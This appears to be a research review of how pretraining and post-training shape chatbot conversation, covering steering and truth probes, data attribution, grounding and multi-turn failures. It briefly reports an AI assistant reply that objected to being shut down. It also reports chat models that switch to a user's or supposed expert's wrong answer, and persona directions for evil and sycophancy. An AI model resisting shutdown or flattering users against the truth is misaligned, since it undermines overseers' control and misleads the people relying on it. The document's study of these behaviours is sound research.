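The link between question and answer must have come mostly from pretraining, and a further check supports this. The base version of Llama 2 gave the right answer to an instruction a higher probability than the answer to a different instruction in 80.4% of cases, compared with 77.4% for the tuned version. However, the base model gave an even higher probability to text that was not an answer at all.

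The poetry models wrote ordinary answers to requests unrelated to poems. Hewitt and colleagues wrote three rules by hand to see how simple the necessary change could be. One gradually raises the probability of ending the text, another discourages repetition, and the third changes the probabilities of 15 words. Llama 2 with these rules won 24.4% of comparisons, ten times as many as without them, even though no rule refers to the instruction.

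An, Kim and Kim (2024) trained four newer base models on answers alone in a parallel study, *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*. Averaged over three sets of answers, the acceptance rate was 84% for Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights and 90% for the version with 9 billion. The comparison models in both studies had received only modest instruction training, so these results don't show that training on answers alone would produce a current commercial chatbot.

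### Does post-training only select a style?

Zhou and colleagues proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. The difficulty is in saying what counts as superficial. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, suggest measuring the amount of information needed to adapt a model. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

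C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ.

Nobody can compute this length exactly, but the length of any program that reaches the score is an upper limit. The team tried programs containing prompts, training examples or small sets of extra weights, and used the model itself to compress the text.

A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the largest Olmo 3 base model's score on school mathematics problems to 72.2%. Without adaptation, none of the three base models tested had scored above 29.6%. Following instructions took more information, though still far less than the terabytes of text used in pretraining. The models needed a little over 10 million bits, about 1.25 megabytes, to reach their best scores on IFEval, which uses code to check whether an answer meets the stated requirements.

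The best scores that Vergara-Browne and colleagues could obtain from SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, rose after post-training from 58.4% to 82.8% in mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. They point out that the post-training data included training material for both tests, which could explain part of the improvement. A better program for the base model might also exist. IFEval is an imperfect measure of understanding, because a 7-billion-weight network that began with random weights reached 26.6%.

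There is also direct evidence against the hypothesis. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial knowledge as what a base model can gain from changing only its last layer, which turns internal states into token probabilities. This change made models safer and less toxic, but they still did worse than fully trained models on mathematics and TruthfulQA, so the paper concludes that post-training also supplies something deeper.

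Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that there is no reason to restrict superficial changes to the last layer, and that other programs are shorter and more accurate. To answer critics who found that scores keep rising with more post-training, they make the target score part of the definition. This settles some of the dispute but makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because they decline to say how short the program must be or how high the score. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, that a small amount of information can bring out a lot of ability that pretraining has already built. Most of that evidence concerns mathematics, translation and formatting requirements rather than long conversations.

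### Base models that have already seen chatbots

Many recent base models were trained on chatbot conversations during pretraining, which would make all these results less surprising. Olmo 3's midtraining included instructions and answers, and Qwen2's developers reported including instruction data in its pretraining. Four of the six pairs in Kang's results are later Qwen models, so we can't tell from the near-perfect scores on chatbot logs what a model learns from ordinary web text alone. This objection applies less to the Reddit result, because those conversations are between people.

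Researchers have partly tested the objection. Hewitt and colleagues included an early OLMo model because its developers had not intentionally added instruction data to its pretraining, and training on answers alone worked as well on it as on Llama 2. Vergara-Browne's team used the Olmo 3 checkpoints from the end of main pretraining, before midtraining. Both models' training data still included chatbot text that people had posted on ordinary web pages.

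Models trained only on text from before ChatGPT's release offer a stricter test. One example is the assistant that developers made in 2021 by prompting a base model with fourteen sample conversations. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) gave the same instruction training to a series of base models, each trained only on text dated up to a given year. The table shows how often an automatic judge preferred each model to a small Qwen chat model.

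| Last year of pretraining text | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 1999 | 12.6 |
| 2005 | 13.2 |
| 2010 | 16.2 |
| 2024 | 16.8 |

Fourteen more years of text, including two after ChatGPT's release, added only 0.6 points to the 2010 model's score. The low scores throughout are unsurprising because the Qwen model had trained on about 31 times as much text. When prompted with lists of presidents, no model correctly named the winner of an election after its cut-off, which suggests the dates were mostly reliable.

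But the instruction training used about 425,000 examples, over 400 times as many as LIMA, and language models had written many of them. He and colleagues removed examples that depended on knowledge from after 1999, but this does not remove the style of a modern chatbot. Their results show that a model can become a basic assistant without chatbot text in pretraining, but not how much of that ability it had before the instruction training.

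*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-weight model whose training data contained no web text. It was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. On tests of language understanding and arithmetic, it performed similarly to a model with the same architecture trained on FineWeb with the same amount of computation, though it did worse on average across standard tests.

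The noise in this text came from the software that read it from scanned pages. With the same amount of computation, models trained on conventionally scanned text achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning rules raised this to about 70%. As with filtered web pages, removing errors helped models learn more from the same computation, but they could still learn usable language from text that contained many errors.

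To make the model conversational, the team first trained it on questions and answers drawn from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works. They then trained it to produce answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred, which raised Claude's average rating of its instruction-following from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The last stage of training used conversations between the model and Claude Opus 4.6. Modern chatbots therefore influenced the finished model, and only the starting score of 2.0 reflects historical text alone. The model also knew details of the Second World War, so the corpus must have included some later material.

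According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the project has released the base model, the conversational version and the web-trained twin. Giving the twin the same post-training as the conversational version and comparing the two in conversation would be a good test of how much web text contributes.

### From a plausible turn to a useful partner

A partner has to do more than produce one good reply. The two turns of MT-Bench give some idea of the difference.

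| Model | Base with URIAL, first turn | Base with URIAL, second turn | Chat, first turn | Chat, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

GPT-4's base model was one point behind the chat version on the first turn and four points behind on the second. The larger gap on the second turn is partly due to the prompt, because URIAL's examples all end after one answer. When Zhao and colleagues used two-turn examples with Llama 3.1 8B, its second-turn score rose from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, which closed more than half the gap to the chat version's 7.73. Prompting with good examples and training on the same examples gave almost identical scores on the first turn, but training gave clearly better scores on the second.

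Keeping the speaker consistent is a separate problem. Kang and colleagues note that a short description of a speaker fits many people, so two runs of a base model from the same description may produce speakers with conflicting traits. They do not regard this as an error, since the model is sampling from everyone who fits. To keep one speaker, a user has to add each new trait to the context or begin with a long life story. A chat model starts with a single voice, so it is easier to rely on in conversation but imitates the public less well.

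A fitting reply also doesn't always do everything the user asked. On a test that divides each request into separate requirements, An and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B met 69% of them after training on answers alone and 77% after training on the same answers paired with their instructions. In one case, a user asked for exam questions about thermodynamics with keywords after each question. The model trained on answers alone wrote suitable questions but put the keywords before them.

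## What measurements inside networks and tracing to training text show

When a base model writes a fitting reply, it may have inferred who is speaking and in what kind of document, as the latent-source theory predicts, or it may have used shallower cues that lead to the same words. To find out which, some researchers examine the network's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. Others estimate which training documents contributed most to a model's output.

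### Probes and steering

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from a network's activations. In steering, researchers find a direction that corresponds to a property, add it to the activations while the model writes, and observe how the text changes.

Probing and steering can use the same calculation. Suppose a layer produced only two numbers per token, and that they averaged (3, 1) over rude replies and (1, 1) over polite ones. The difference, (2, 0), is a direction for rudeness. A probe would classify a new reply by its first number, and steering would add some multiple of (2, 0) to the layer's output at every token. Real layers produce thousands of numbers per token, but the arithmetic is the same.

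A successful probe proves that the activations contain the information, but *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) points out that the model may not use it when it writes. The classifier may also be inferring most of the information itself, because activations always carry some trace of the words in the text. Steering gives better evidence about causes, because changing the activations changes the text. But a large change can create activations that never occur in normal use, and one direction may carry several properties at once.

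Probes can identify the type of document a network is reading. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of Mistral 7B as it read passages of instruction, explanation, speech, narrative and code. The best probe reached an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. On real web pages of eight kinds, including news reports, personal blogs and discussions, the best score was 0.71. The same probes did worse on a copy of the network with random weights, so training had added information about document type beyond what the words alone leave in the activations. A chat version of Mistral had written the first set of passages, so the lower score is the better guide to web text.

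The team did not try steering, so the result does not show that Mistral uses this information. The experiment in which a trivia site's address raised a model's test scores is better evidence that the apparent source affects an answer.

### Where the assistant's character comes from

*The Assistant Axis* describes an attempt to find the direction in a chatbot's activations that corresponds to its usual character. The researchers chose 275 characters, such as a consultant, a reviewer, a bard and a ghost. They had chat models answer 240 questions as each character under five instructions, which gave 1,200 answers per character. Another language model judged how fully each answer took on the role. The researchers averaged the activations over the answers for each character, and over the answers the models gave as themselves. The Assistant Axis is the average for the answers the models gave as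 themselves minus the average over all the characters that a model played fully.

In the three chat models studied most closely, the largest difference among the characters ran from fantastical figures to professional ones, with the ordinary assistant almost at the professional end. Differences between characters accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in the models' activations on real chatbot conversations. The rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the replies.

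To test whether post-training had created the axis, the researchers extracted it from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the base versions. They then had the base models continue openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times per opening at each steering strength. With the axis added, the speakers in these continuations more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and as friendly or kind. Mentions of a religious or spiritual purpose fell sharply in both models. The researchers conclude that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters already present in the base models, and that associations such as being an AI come later.

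The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion. If post-training had created the direction from nothing, adding it to a base model should have had no such consistent effect. But the openings called for a self-description rather than a reply to anyone, and the test doesn't measure how much of a chatbot's behaviour comes from these characters. The researchers also found that the main differences among characters were nearly identical in Gemma's base and chat versions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had fed the base model answers that the chat version wrote. It shows that the base model distinguishes the characters when it reads them, which is easier than writing them.

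Both base models also date from 2024, so they may have learned some of these characters from chatbot text on the web rather than from human conversation.

The axis also roughly tracks which character the model is speaking as during a conversation. The researchers had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The chat models stayed near the assistant end when they discussed code or edited text, and moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of their own nature. The user's latest message predicted the position of the next reply fairly well (explaining 53% to 77% of the variation) but hardly predicted the change from the previous reply (10%). The character therefore seems to depend more on the latest message than on the model's previous position, though each message also reflects the conversation that led to it.

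### Traits that appear early in pretraining

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) tested inheritance in reverse, by extracting directions from unfinished base models and adding them to the finished chat model. They used 17 versions of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3, saved at different points in pretraining, and studied four traits: evil, sycophancy (agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right), rudeness and humour. To suit base models, each prompt described a character called Alex and a situation, such as finding a neighbour's wallet, and the model continued the story. The team calculated the direction for each trait by taking the average activations for the character with the trait and subtracting the average for the opposite character.

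Usable directions appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. They might exist even earlier, since the method works only once a model can write coherent text. The early directions also steered the finished chat model, although they were still far from their final form. The cosine similarity between the earliest and final directions was about 0.3, where 1 means identical and two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would score close to 0.

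This is stronger evidence of inheritance than the test with Gemma and Llama, because Olmo's developers kept instructions and chats out of the main stage of pretraining. The results support the claim that directions for some broad traits survive post-training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues go further and conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts its strength, but their results do not show where an assistant's particular combination of traits comes from. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes the hypothesis that post-training assembles this combination from fragments of many speakers, and warns that the result could include values that nobody intended.

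### Directions for truth

Several teams have found a direction in activations that separates true statements from false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) explains why next-token prediction could produce such a direction. If false statements tend to appear together, a model that encodes whether an earlier statement was false can better predict the next one.

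They trained small transformers on sequences of two facts. In a share ρ of the sequences both facts were correct, and in the others both were random. With many possible wrong answers, a model that knows which kind of sequence it is reading saves

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits

on the second fact. The saving is one bit if half the sequences are true and only 0.08 bits if 99% are. Even at 99%, the networks learned the distinction, but late. They memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training and began to separate true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500.

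When the simplest of these networks reads "France", it retrieves the stored answer "Paris" and subtracts the answer given in the text. If the two match, they cancel, and the remaining activations have a smaller overall magnitude. A later step rescales the activations to a fixed overall magnitude, which enlarges whatever remains, including the prediction for the second fact. The network is therefore more confident in its stored knowledge after a true statement than after a false one.

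Llama 3 8B, a full-size model, behaved similarly. It gave the correct ending of a statement less than a quarter as much probability after two false sentences as after two true ones. Adding the truth direction to its activations tended to restore some of the lost probability. Ravfogel and colleagues don't claim that Llama uses the same mechanism as their small networks.

Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. They report that "certain-false" events in news articles occur together about twice as often as expected by chance. But this label marks events that the text presents as not having happened, so it would also cover an accurate report that talks did not take place. "True" in this work also means whatever the training text usually says about a subject, so a network with such a direction could place a popular myth on the true side.

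Truth probes also fail in several ways. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on plain statements gave almost perfectly reversed answers on negated statements in early layers, and worked on both kinds only in middle layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) argues that success with negation depends more on the model than on the probe, though it counts any result better than chance as success. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes transferred among three sets of factual questions but generally not to other kinds of task.

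The probe failure that matters most for conversation occurs when a model changes its answer to agree with a user. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked chat models science and mathematics questions, asked again after a supposed expert had proposed an answer, and collected the cases in which the model switched to the expert's answer. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements barely detected these cases in Llama 3.3 70B, scoring about 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on every kind of truth at once did well, so a general truth direction exists, but training on the usual examples doesn't find it.

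Steering the model by adding a direction specific to one kind of truth made it more confident in correct answers, while adding the general direction made it slightly worse. The general direction can therefore be easy for a probe to detect without helping the model produce true answers.

Post-training had also changed these representations. In the base versions of the Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion weights, probes trained on ordinary statements scored 0.74 on the cases of agreement, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. This suggests that post-training does more than adjust the strength of what pretraining built.

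### Why broad distinctions come first

Olmo 3 acquired a usable direction for evil early in pretraining but barely had one for humour by the end. The small transformers learned facts long before they separated truth from falsehood. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) offers a mathematical reason why some distinctions take longer to learn than others.

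One analysis represents a training text as a table with a row for each word and a column for each context. A cell holds 1 if the word ever follows that context and 0 otherwise. After subtracting each column's average, the analysis uses singular value decomposition to split the table into independent patterns. Each pattern contrasts some words with others, and its singular value measures how much of the table it accounts for.

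Take four words, "dog", "trout", "tulip" and "oak", and eight contexts. Two contexts fit both animals, two fit both plants, and each of the other four fits a single word. The pattern that separates animals from plants then has a singular value of √5, or about 2.24. The patterns that separate "dog" from "trout" and "tulip" from "oak" each have a value of 1. In the simplified network that Zhao and Thrampoulidis analyse,

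time to learn a pattern ∝ 1 / singular value,

so the network separates animals from plants in less than half the time it needs to tell a dog from a trout. The broad distinction helps with more contexts, so it gets a stronger push from training. A two-layer transformer showed the same order. It separated animals from plants within 20 passes over its data, and learned finer groups, such as things that live in water, between passes 40 and 200.

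The proof uses squared error instead of the usual loss and lets the representation of each context vary freely, ignoring how a transformer computes it. The order can also change with the training method. In *The implicit geometry of language* (2025), Zhao reports that a network learns rare classes sooner when the loss gives them more weight.

This is another reason to expect a network trained on web text to learn to recognise the type of page before it learns to keep a speaker consistent, since the type of page affects the next word in far more contexts. Noise should delay the finer distinctions more, because less text supports them. These studies don't directly test either prediction.

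### Tracing outputs to training documents

The most direct way to measure what a document contributed to a model would be to retrain the model without it. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that this usually takes too much computation, so researchers estimate the result. For a training document z and an output q, the standard estimate is

influence = −g(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(q).

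Here g(z) and g(q) are gradients, which measure how the loss on the document and the loss on the output would change with each of the model's weights. H describes the curvature of the loss as those weights change together. A negative result means that counting the document more heavily in training would make the output more likely.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied this method to models with up to 52 billion weights. The passages that most influenced small models' output mostly shared words with it, while those for larger models more often shared its ideas. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared factual questions with mathematical ones. The influential documents often contained the answers to the factual questions, but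 for the mathematical questions they seldom contained the answers and instead showed how to carry out similar procedures.

Even factual answers can depend on documents that don't state the fact. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites later tracing work in which influential examples supplied only general expectations about the person or relation in the question. This fits the theory that a model combines patterns from many documents, and makes it harder to identify the pages that taught a skill.

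The estimates can also poorly predict what happens when researchers change the data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimated and actual effects matched only weakly. Matlin and colleagues describe how Coalson and colleagues traced the toxic output of a small model. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model clearly worse at predicting text. High scores had gone to toxic passages, but also to common function words and stray tokens in harmless documents. Penalising a few individual tokens during training worked far better, reducing toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10.

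### Junk that helps to build a useful mechanism

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) traced induction heads, rather than outputs, to training text. Induction heads are attention components that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "B". Reusing a name or phrase from an earlier turn in a conversation requires something like this.

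The training samples that most influenced these heads were highly repetitive, and included LaTeX and XML markup, database rows and a meaningless string that repeated the same four letters. The team then retrained models with 14 million to 160 million weights. The heads formed later when the team left out high-influence samples, up to 10% of the total, and sooner when it repeated them. Making the same changes to random samples had little effect. The models' ability to use earlier text to predict later text rose and fell with the heads.

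Some text that a reader would call garbage therefore helped build a mechanism useful for coherent text. But no particular garbage was necessary, because the heads eventually reached about the same strength in every version. They kept developing even when the team masked 95% of the samples during the period when the heads normally form.

### Parallel phrases and learning from the prompt

In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, called in-context learning, and looked for a less obvious kind of repetition in training text. Ordinary pages often contain parallel structures, which are pairs of phrases built on a similar template, even though they contain few lists of examples. One of their examples is a medical article that mentions "mortality rates again in 2015"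 and later "Infant mortality in 2013".

To find such pairs, the researchers gave a small GPT-2 one training step on earlier phrases in a passage and measured the change in its prediction of a later one:

strength = log p(later token) after the step − log p(later token) before it.

If training on the earlier phrases improved prediction of the later ones, the phrases probably shared a pattern. The paired phrases were 343 tokens apart on average, far enough to span several turns of a conversation.

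The team then replaced the last token of the later phrase in the strongest pairs with a random token and continued training GPT-2 models on the altered text. For comparison, they replaced the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The table shows average accuracy, in percentage points above guessing, on nine simple tasks such as changing the tense of a verb.

| Weights in the model | Unaltered text | Random tokens replaced | Parallel structures disrupted |
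|---|---|---|---|
| 345 million | 34.8 | 34.9 | 16.7 |
| 744 million | 38.6 | 42.6 | 24.3 |
| 1.6 billion | 38.7 | 41.2 | 24.0 |

Disrupting parallel structures lowered accuracy by an average of 51% across all four model sizes, relative to unaltered text, compared with about 2% for random replacement. The drop was smaller in the two largest models, at 37% and 38%. Accuracy still fell by 38% on average when the researchers left repeated word pairs intact, so exact repetition was only part of the cause. The models also learned the tasks about equally well from further training on examples, so they had mainly lost the ability to learn from the prompt.

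The experiment started with models that could already learn in context. Besides removing parallel structures, the random tokens taught these models to expect no pattern where one used to be. Chen, Zhao and colleagues chose this method partly because it lets a model unlearn what it had learned. The result shows that in-context learning can depend heavily on parallel structures, but a new model trained without them might acquire some of the ability in another way.

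Forum threads contain many parallel structures because their questions and answers repeat the same form. Recipes, league tables and product listings also contain them, which suggests that pages without conversation may help a model follow a conversation.

Tracing studies have barely addressed this question. Grosse and colleagues traced a few single replies by an AI assistant, including one in which it objected to being shut down. No published study appears to trace how a model learned to use an earlier turn, accept a correction or keep a speaker consistent. A direct test would be to train one model without forum threads and another without an equal amount of other text, then compare how well they converse.

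## What predicting web text does not teach about conversation

A transcript records what people wrote, but not what they knew, saw or wanted, and it often stops before showing whether a reply helped. A model trained on transcripts is therefore in much the same position as someone overhearing strangers. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 1989 experiment in which Schober and Clark tested how overhearing affects understanding. One person described cards to a partner, who had to pick out the right ones, while a third person only listened. The partner did better than the listener because the partner could ask questions.

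*LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025) tested models that handle both images and text in the role of listener. None improved consistently as it read more rounds of conversation between the same two people, although human listeners do. The models were from GPT-4o's generation, so newer ones may do better.

### When a model treats its guess as evidence

Hidden knowledge causes a further problem when a model stops predicting other people's words and starts writing its own. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate this with an example of two closed boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of these games, in which the opened box always contains the prize but the expert's knowledge does not appear.

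The model now has to play in the expert's place. It does not know where the prize is, so it picks each box half the time, as the expert did. In its training data, the expert always picked the box with the prize, so once the model has picked box 1, it predicts with certainty that the prize is there, even though the correct probability is still 50%.

An expert's choice is evidence about what the expert knew, whereas the model's own guess is evidence of nothing. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the choice and o what happens next. A model that treats its choice as the expert's calculates

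P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a),

when it should leave out the middle factor, P(a | θ).

This mistake can outweigh evidence against the guess. In another of their examples, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. At first, the model gives each machine a 20% chance of being the best. Suppose it tries machine 3 and wins nothing. Its probability that machine 3 is the best rises to 33% with the extra factor but falls to 8% without it. Ortega and colleagues show three simulated runs of 20 rounds with the factor, two of which settled on a wrong machine. All three runs without it ended up mostly playing the best one.

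Someone who writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu has usually seen the menu. A model that guesses "cheeseburgers" may then continue as if it had seen the menu, even after the user says the menu is tacos. The effect is small when the context already includes the fact the model would otherwise have to guess, for instance if the user has pasted in the menu.

More transcripts would not solve this problem, because it comes from imitating people who know something the model does not. The proposed remedy lets the model make its own choice and then has the expert show what they would have done at that point. A recorded conversation can't provide this, since it continues only from what the expert did. Post-training that corrects or rewards the model's own replies could come closer, while training on more sample conversations would again be imitation. Ortega and colleagues did not test any of this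 on a language model.

### Checking what the other person meant

People learn some of what they don't know about each other by asking. Linguists call establishing that both sides understand each other *grounding*. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) counted three signs of it: clarifying questions, follow-up questions, and acknowledgements such as "I see". They used 300 dialogues in which people gave emotional support, taught English or asked for donations. At each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write its own turn.

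The model's turns were on average 77.5% less likely to contain one of these signs. In the emotional support dialogues, 28% of human turns contained a follow-up question and 3% contained a request for clarification, compared with 11% and 0% of GPT-3.5's turns.

Post-training seems to be partly responsible. A version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI trained with an older procedure asked follow-up questions in 29% of its turns, about as often as people did. Shaikh and colleagues also trained the open model Mistral 7B in two stages. The first stage, training on sample conversations, had no clear effect on how well the model's signs of grounding coincided with people's. The second, training on preferences, where the model learns to favour the better-rated of two answers, made the match worse. In the preference data, 18% of the rejected answers contained a question, compared with 14% of the preferred ones.

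The frequencies changed less consistently than the match did. After preference training, follow-up questions fell from 20% to 16% of turns, but acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19%. The comparison began after pretraining, so it does not measure how often a base model would produce follow-up questions.

Pretraining may contribute too. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the many instructional articles on the web bias a model towards answering at once. This is plausible, since the writer of an article can't ask readers what they meant, but nobody seems to have tested it.

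The same study found that in real conversations with chatbots, users clarified something in 6% of their turns and the models in only 2%. This gap is limited evidence against the models, because human assistants in the MultiWOZ booking dialogues also asked for clarification in 2% of their turns. Users restated or corrected a request in about 23% of their turns with chatbots and 7% with human assistants, which is a clearer difference, although people ask chatbots for much more varied things than bookings. The chatbots also gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants.

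Shaikh and colleagues then built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 opening requests. A model scores by asking a question when one is needed and answering directly when it is not. Models from 2024 and early 2025 averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from random choice. They almost always answered without asking, so they were right 96% of the time when no question was needed and 2% of the time when one was.

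RIFTS is a rough measure, however. A program decided which requests needed a clarifying question by predicting how the user would continue, and it scored only 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The test labels "What causes tailbone pain?" as needing clarification, though many users would be happy with a direct answer. When the researchers used a similar program to tell a small Llama model when to ask, the model's score rose to 54%. The model could therefore ask questions but did not do so by default.

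### Repairing mistakes and agreeing on names

A misunderstanding that isn't prevented has to be corrected, which linguists call *repair*. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, gave five models 5,111 short mathematics problems, about half of which could not be solved from the information given. They then challenged each answer by asking "Are you sure?", asking whether the particular answer was correct, or suggesting that it should be 36, a number chosen because it was never the right answer.

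GPT-4o kept 99% of its correct answers to solvable problems when challenged, but it also kept over 70% of its wrong ones. A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model corrected between 62% and 70% of its wrong answers, but gave up between 31% and 43% of its correct ones. Users therefore can't reliably find either model's errors by challenging its answers.

The models differ in both their pretraining text and their later training, and Lachenmaier and colleagues tested no base models, so the study can't show which of the two produced such different habits. The instruction to put a final answer in a box may also have encouraged models to give a number for problems that had no answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model and the newest in the study, mentioned a difficulty in about 70% of its wrong answers to unsolvable problems but still gave an answer.

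People who talk for a while also agree on short names for things. Zeng and colleagues studied this with a matching game in which a director described 12 baskets, one at a time, to a matcher who could see 16. Each pair played four rounds with the same baskets. One human pair came to call a basket the "scary rodent". Human pairs improved from 80% to over 90% correct and used fewer words each round.

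The accuracy of pairs of GPT-5.2 models fell from 92% to 77%. They used about three times as many words as people did in the first round and did not become briefer in later rounds. The researchers had turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning to keep its replies quick. With reasoning on, accuracy stayed between 83% and 100% in every round, but they ran each setting only once or twice.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that the models built no common ground even with reasoning, because their accuracy did not rise steadily. But a pair that gets 11 of 12 baskets right has little room to improve. The models' long descriptions, which persisted in the additional experiments, are better evidence. Zeng and colleagues attribute the problem to training text, which they think teaches the conventional meanings of words rather than temporary agreements between two partners. Further training may reduce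 the problem. They cite a 2025 study by Hua, Wang and Artzi in which such training shortened models' messages in a similar game by up to 26%.

### Tasks that a user reveals in stages

Many users do not state everything they want at once. To test how much this matters, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete requests into pieces. The tasks included programming, database queries, arithmetic and summaries. One arithmetic request began with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later messages added that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. GPT-4o mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

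Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on requests split across several messages. The models scored on average 39% lower than when they received the whole request at once. Listing the same pieces in a single message preserved 95% of the original score, so the rewording caused little of the loss. The models could often still do the tasks, but much less reliably. Over ten runs of each task, the 90th percentile of the scores fell by 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100.

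They also tried repeating the user's information, on four of the six tasks.

| How the user gave the information | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original request in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces listed in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then all pieces in a last message | 66.5 | 76.6 |

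In the last row, the final message contains everything in the second row, yet GPT-4o scores 14 points lower. The difference presumably comes from the conversation before that message, which includes the model's own replies. Laban and colleagues found that models often proposed a full solution too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on those assumptions, as we would expect from the argument about guesses and evidence.

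Lowering the temperature to 0 reduced the gap between GPT-4o's good and bad runs from 18 points to 3 when the request was given all at once, but the gap stayed at around 30 when the request was given in stages. Low temperature can remove scattered errors from a single answer, but small differences early in a conversation can still lead to different outcomes.

Some newer models lose fewer points than GPT-4o when a request comes in stages, though they still lose some. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on the same six kinds of task in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. The table shows how many points out of 100 each model lost.

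| Model | Points lost |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 22.4 |

GPT-5.6 Luna's loss is 29% smaller than GPT-4o's. These figures are not comparable with the 2025 ones, because Li's team used temperature 0, scored only the final answer and limited each reply to 1,000 tokens.

In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) used a similar method for questions that require combining several facts. The ten models lost an average of 11.7% of their score when they could search a collection of documents. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 5.4 points out of 100, while Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion weights, lost 0.7, although Gemma's results varied more from run to run. Without the documents, the models lost an average of 4.0 points, including 2.5 from the rewording alone.

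Performance also declines in real conversations. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses threads of patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third. Later questions may be harder to answer, which could explain part of the drop.

Li and colleagues tested whether a model's own words mislead it by replacing all of its replies before the last with the word "Acknowledged" and having it write the final answer again. The average score rose by 2.7 points, roughly a seventh of the average loss. Padding the replacements to the length of the original replies made almost no difference, so shorter context does not explain the gain. Scores rose by 22 points when the model had to write commands for software tools but fell by 13 points in programming, presumably because earlier replies contained useful code. A model's guesses can therefore mislead it, as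 Ortega and colleagues argued, but deleting all its replies also removes work it needs.

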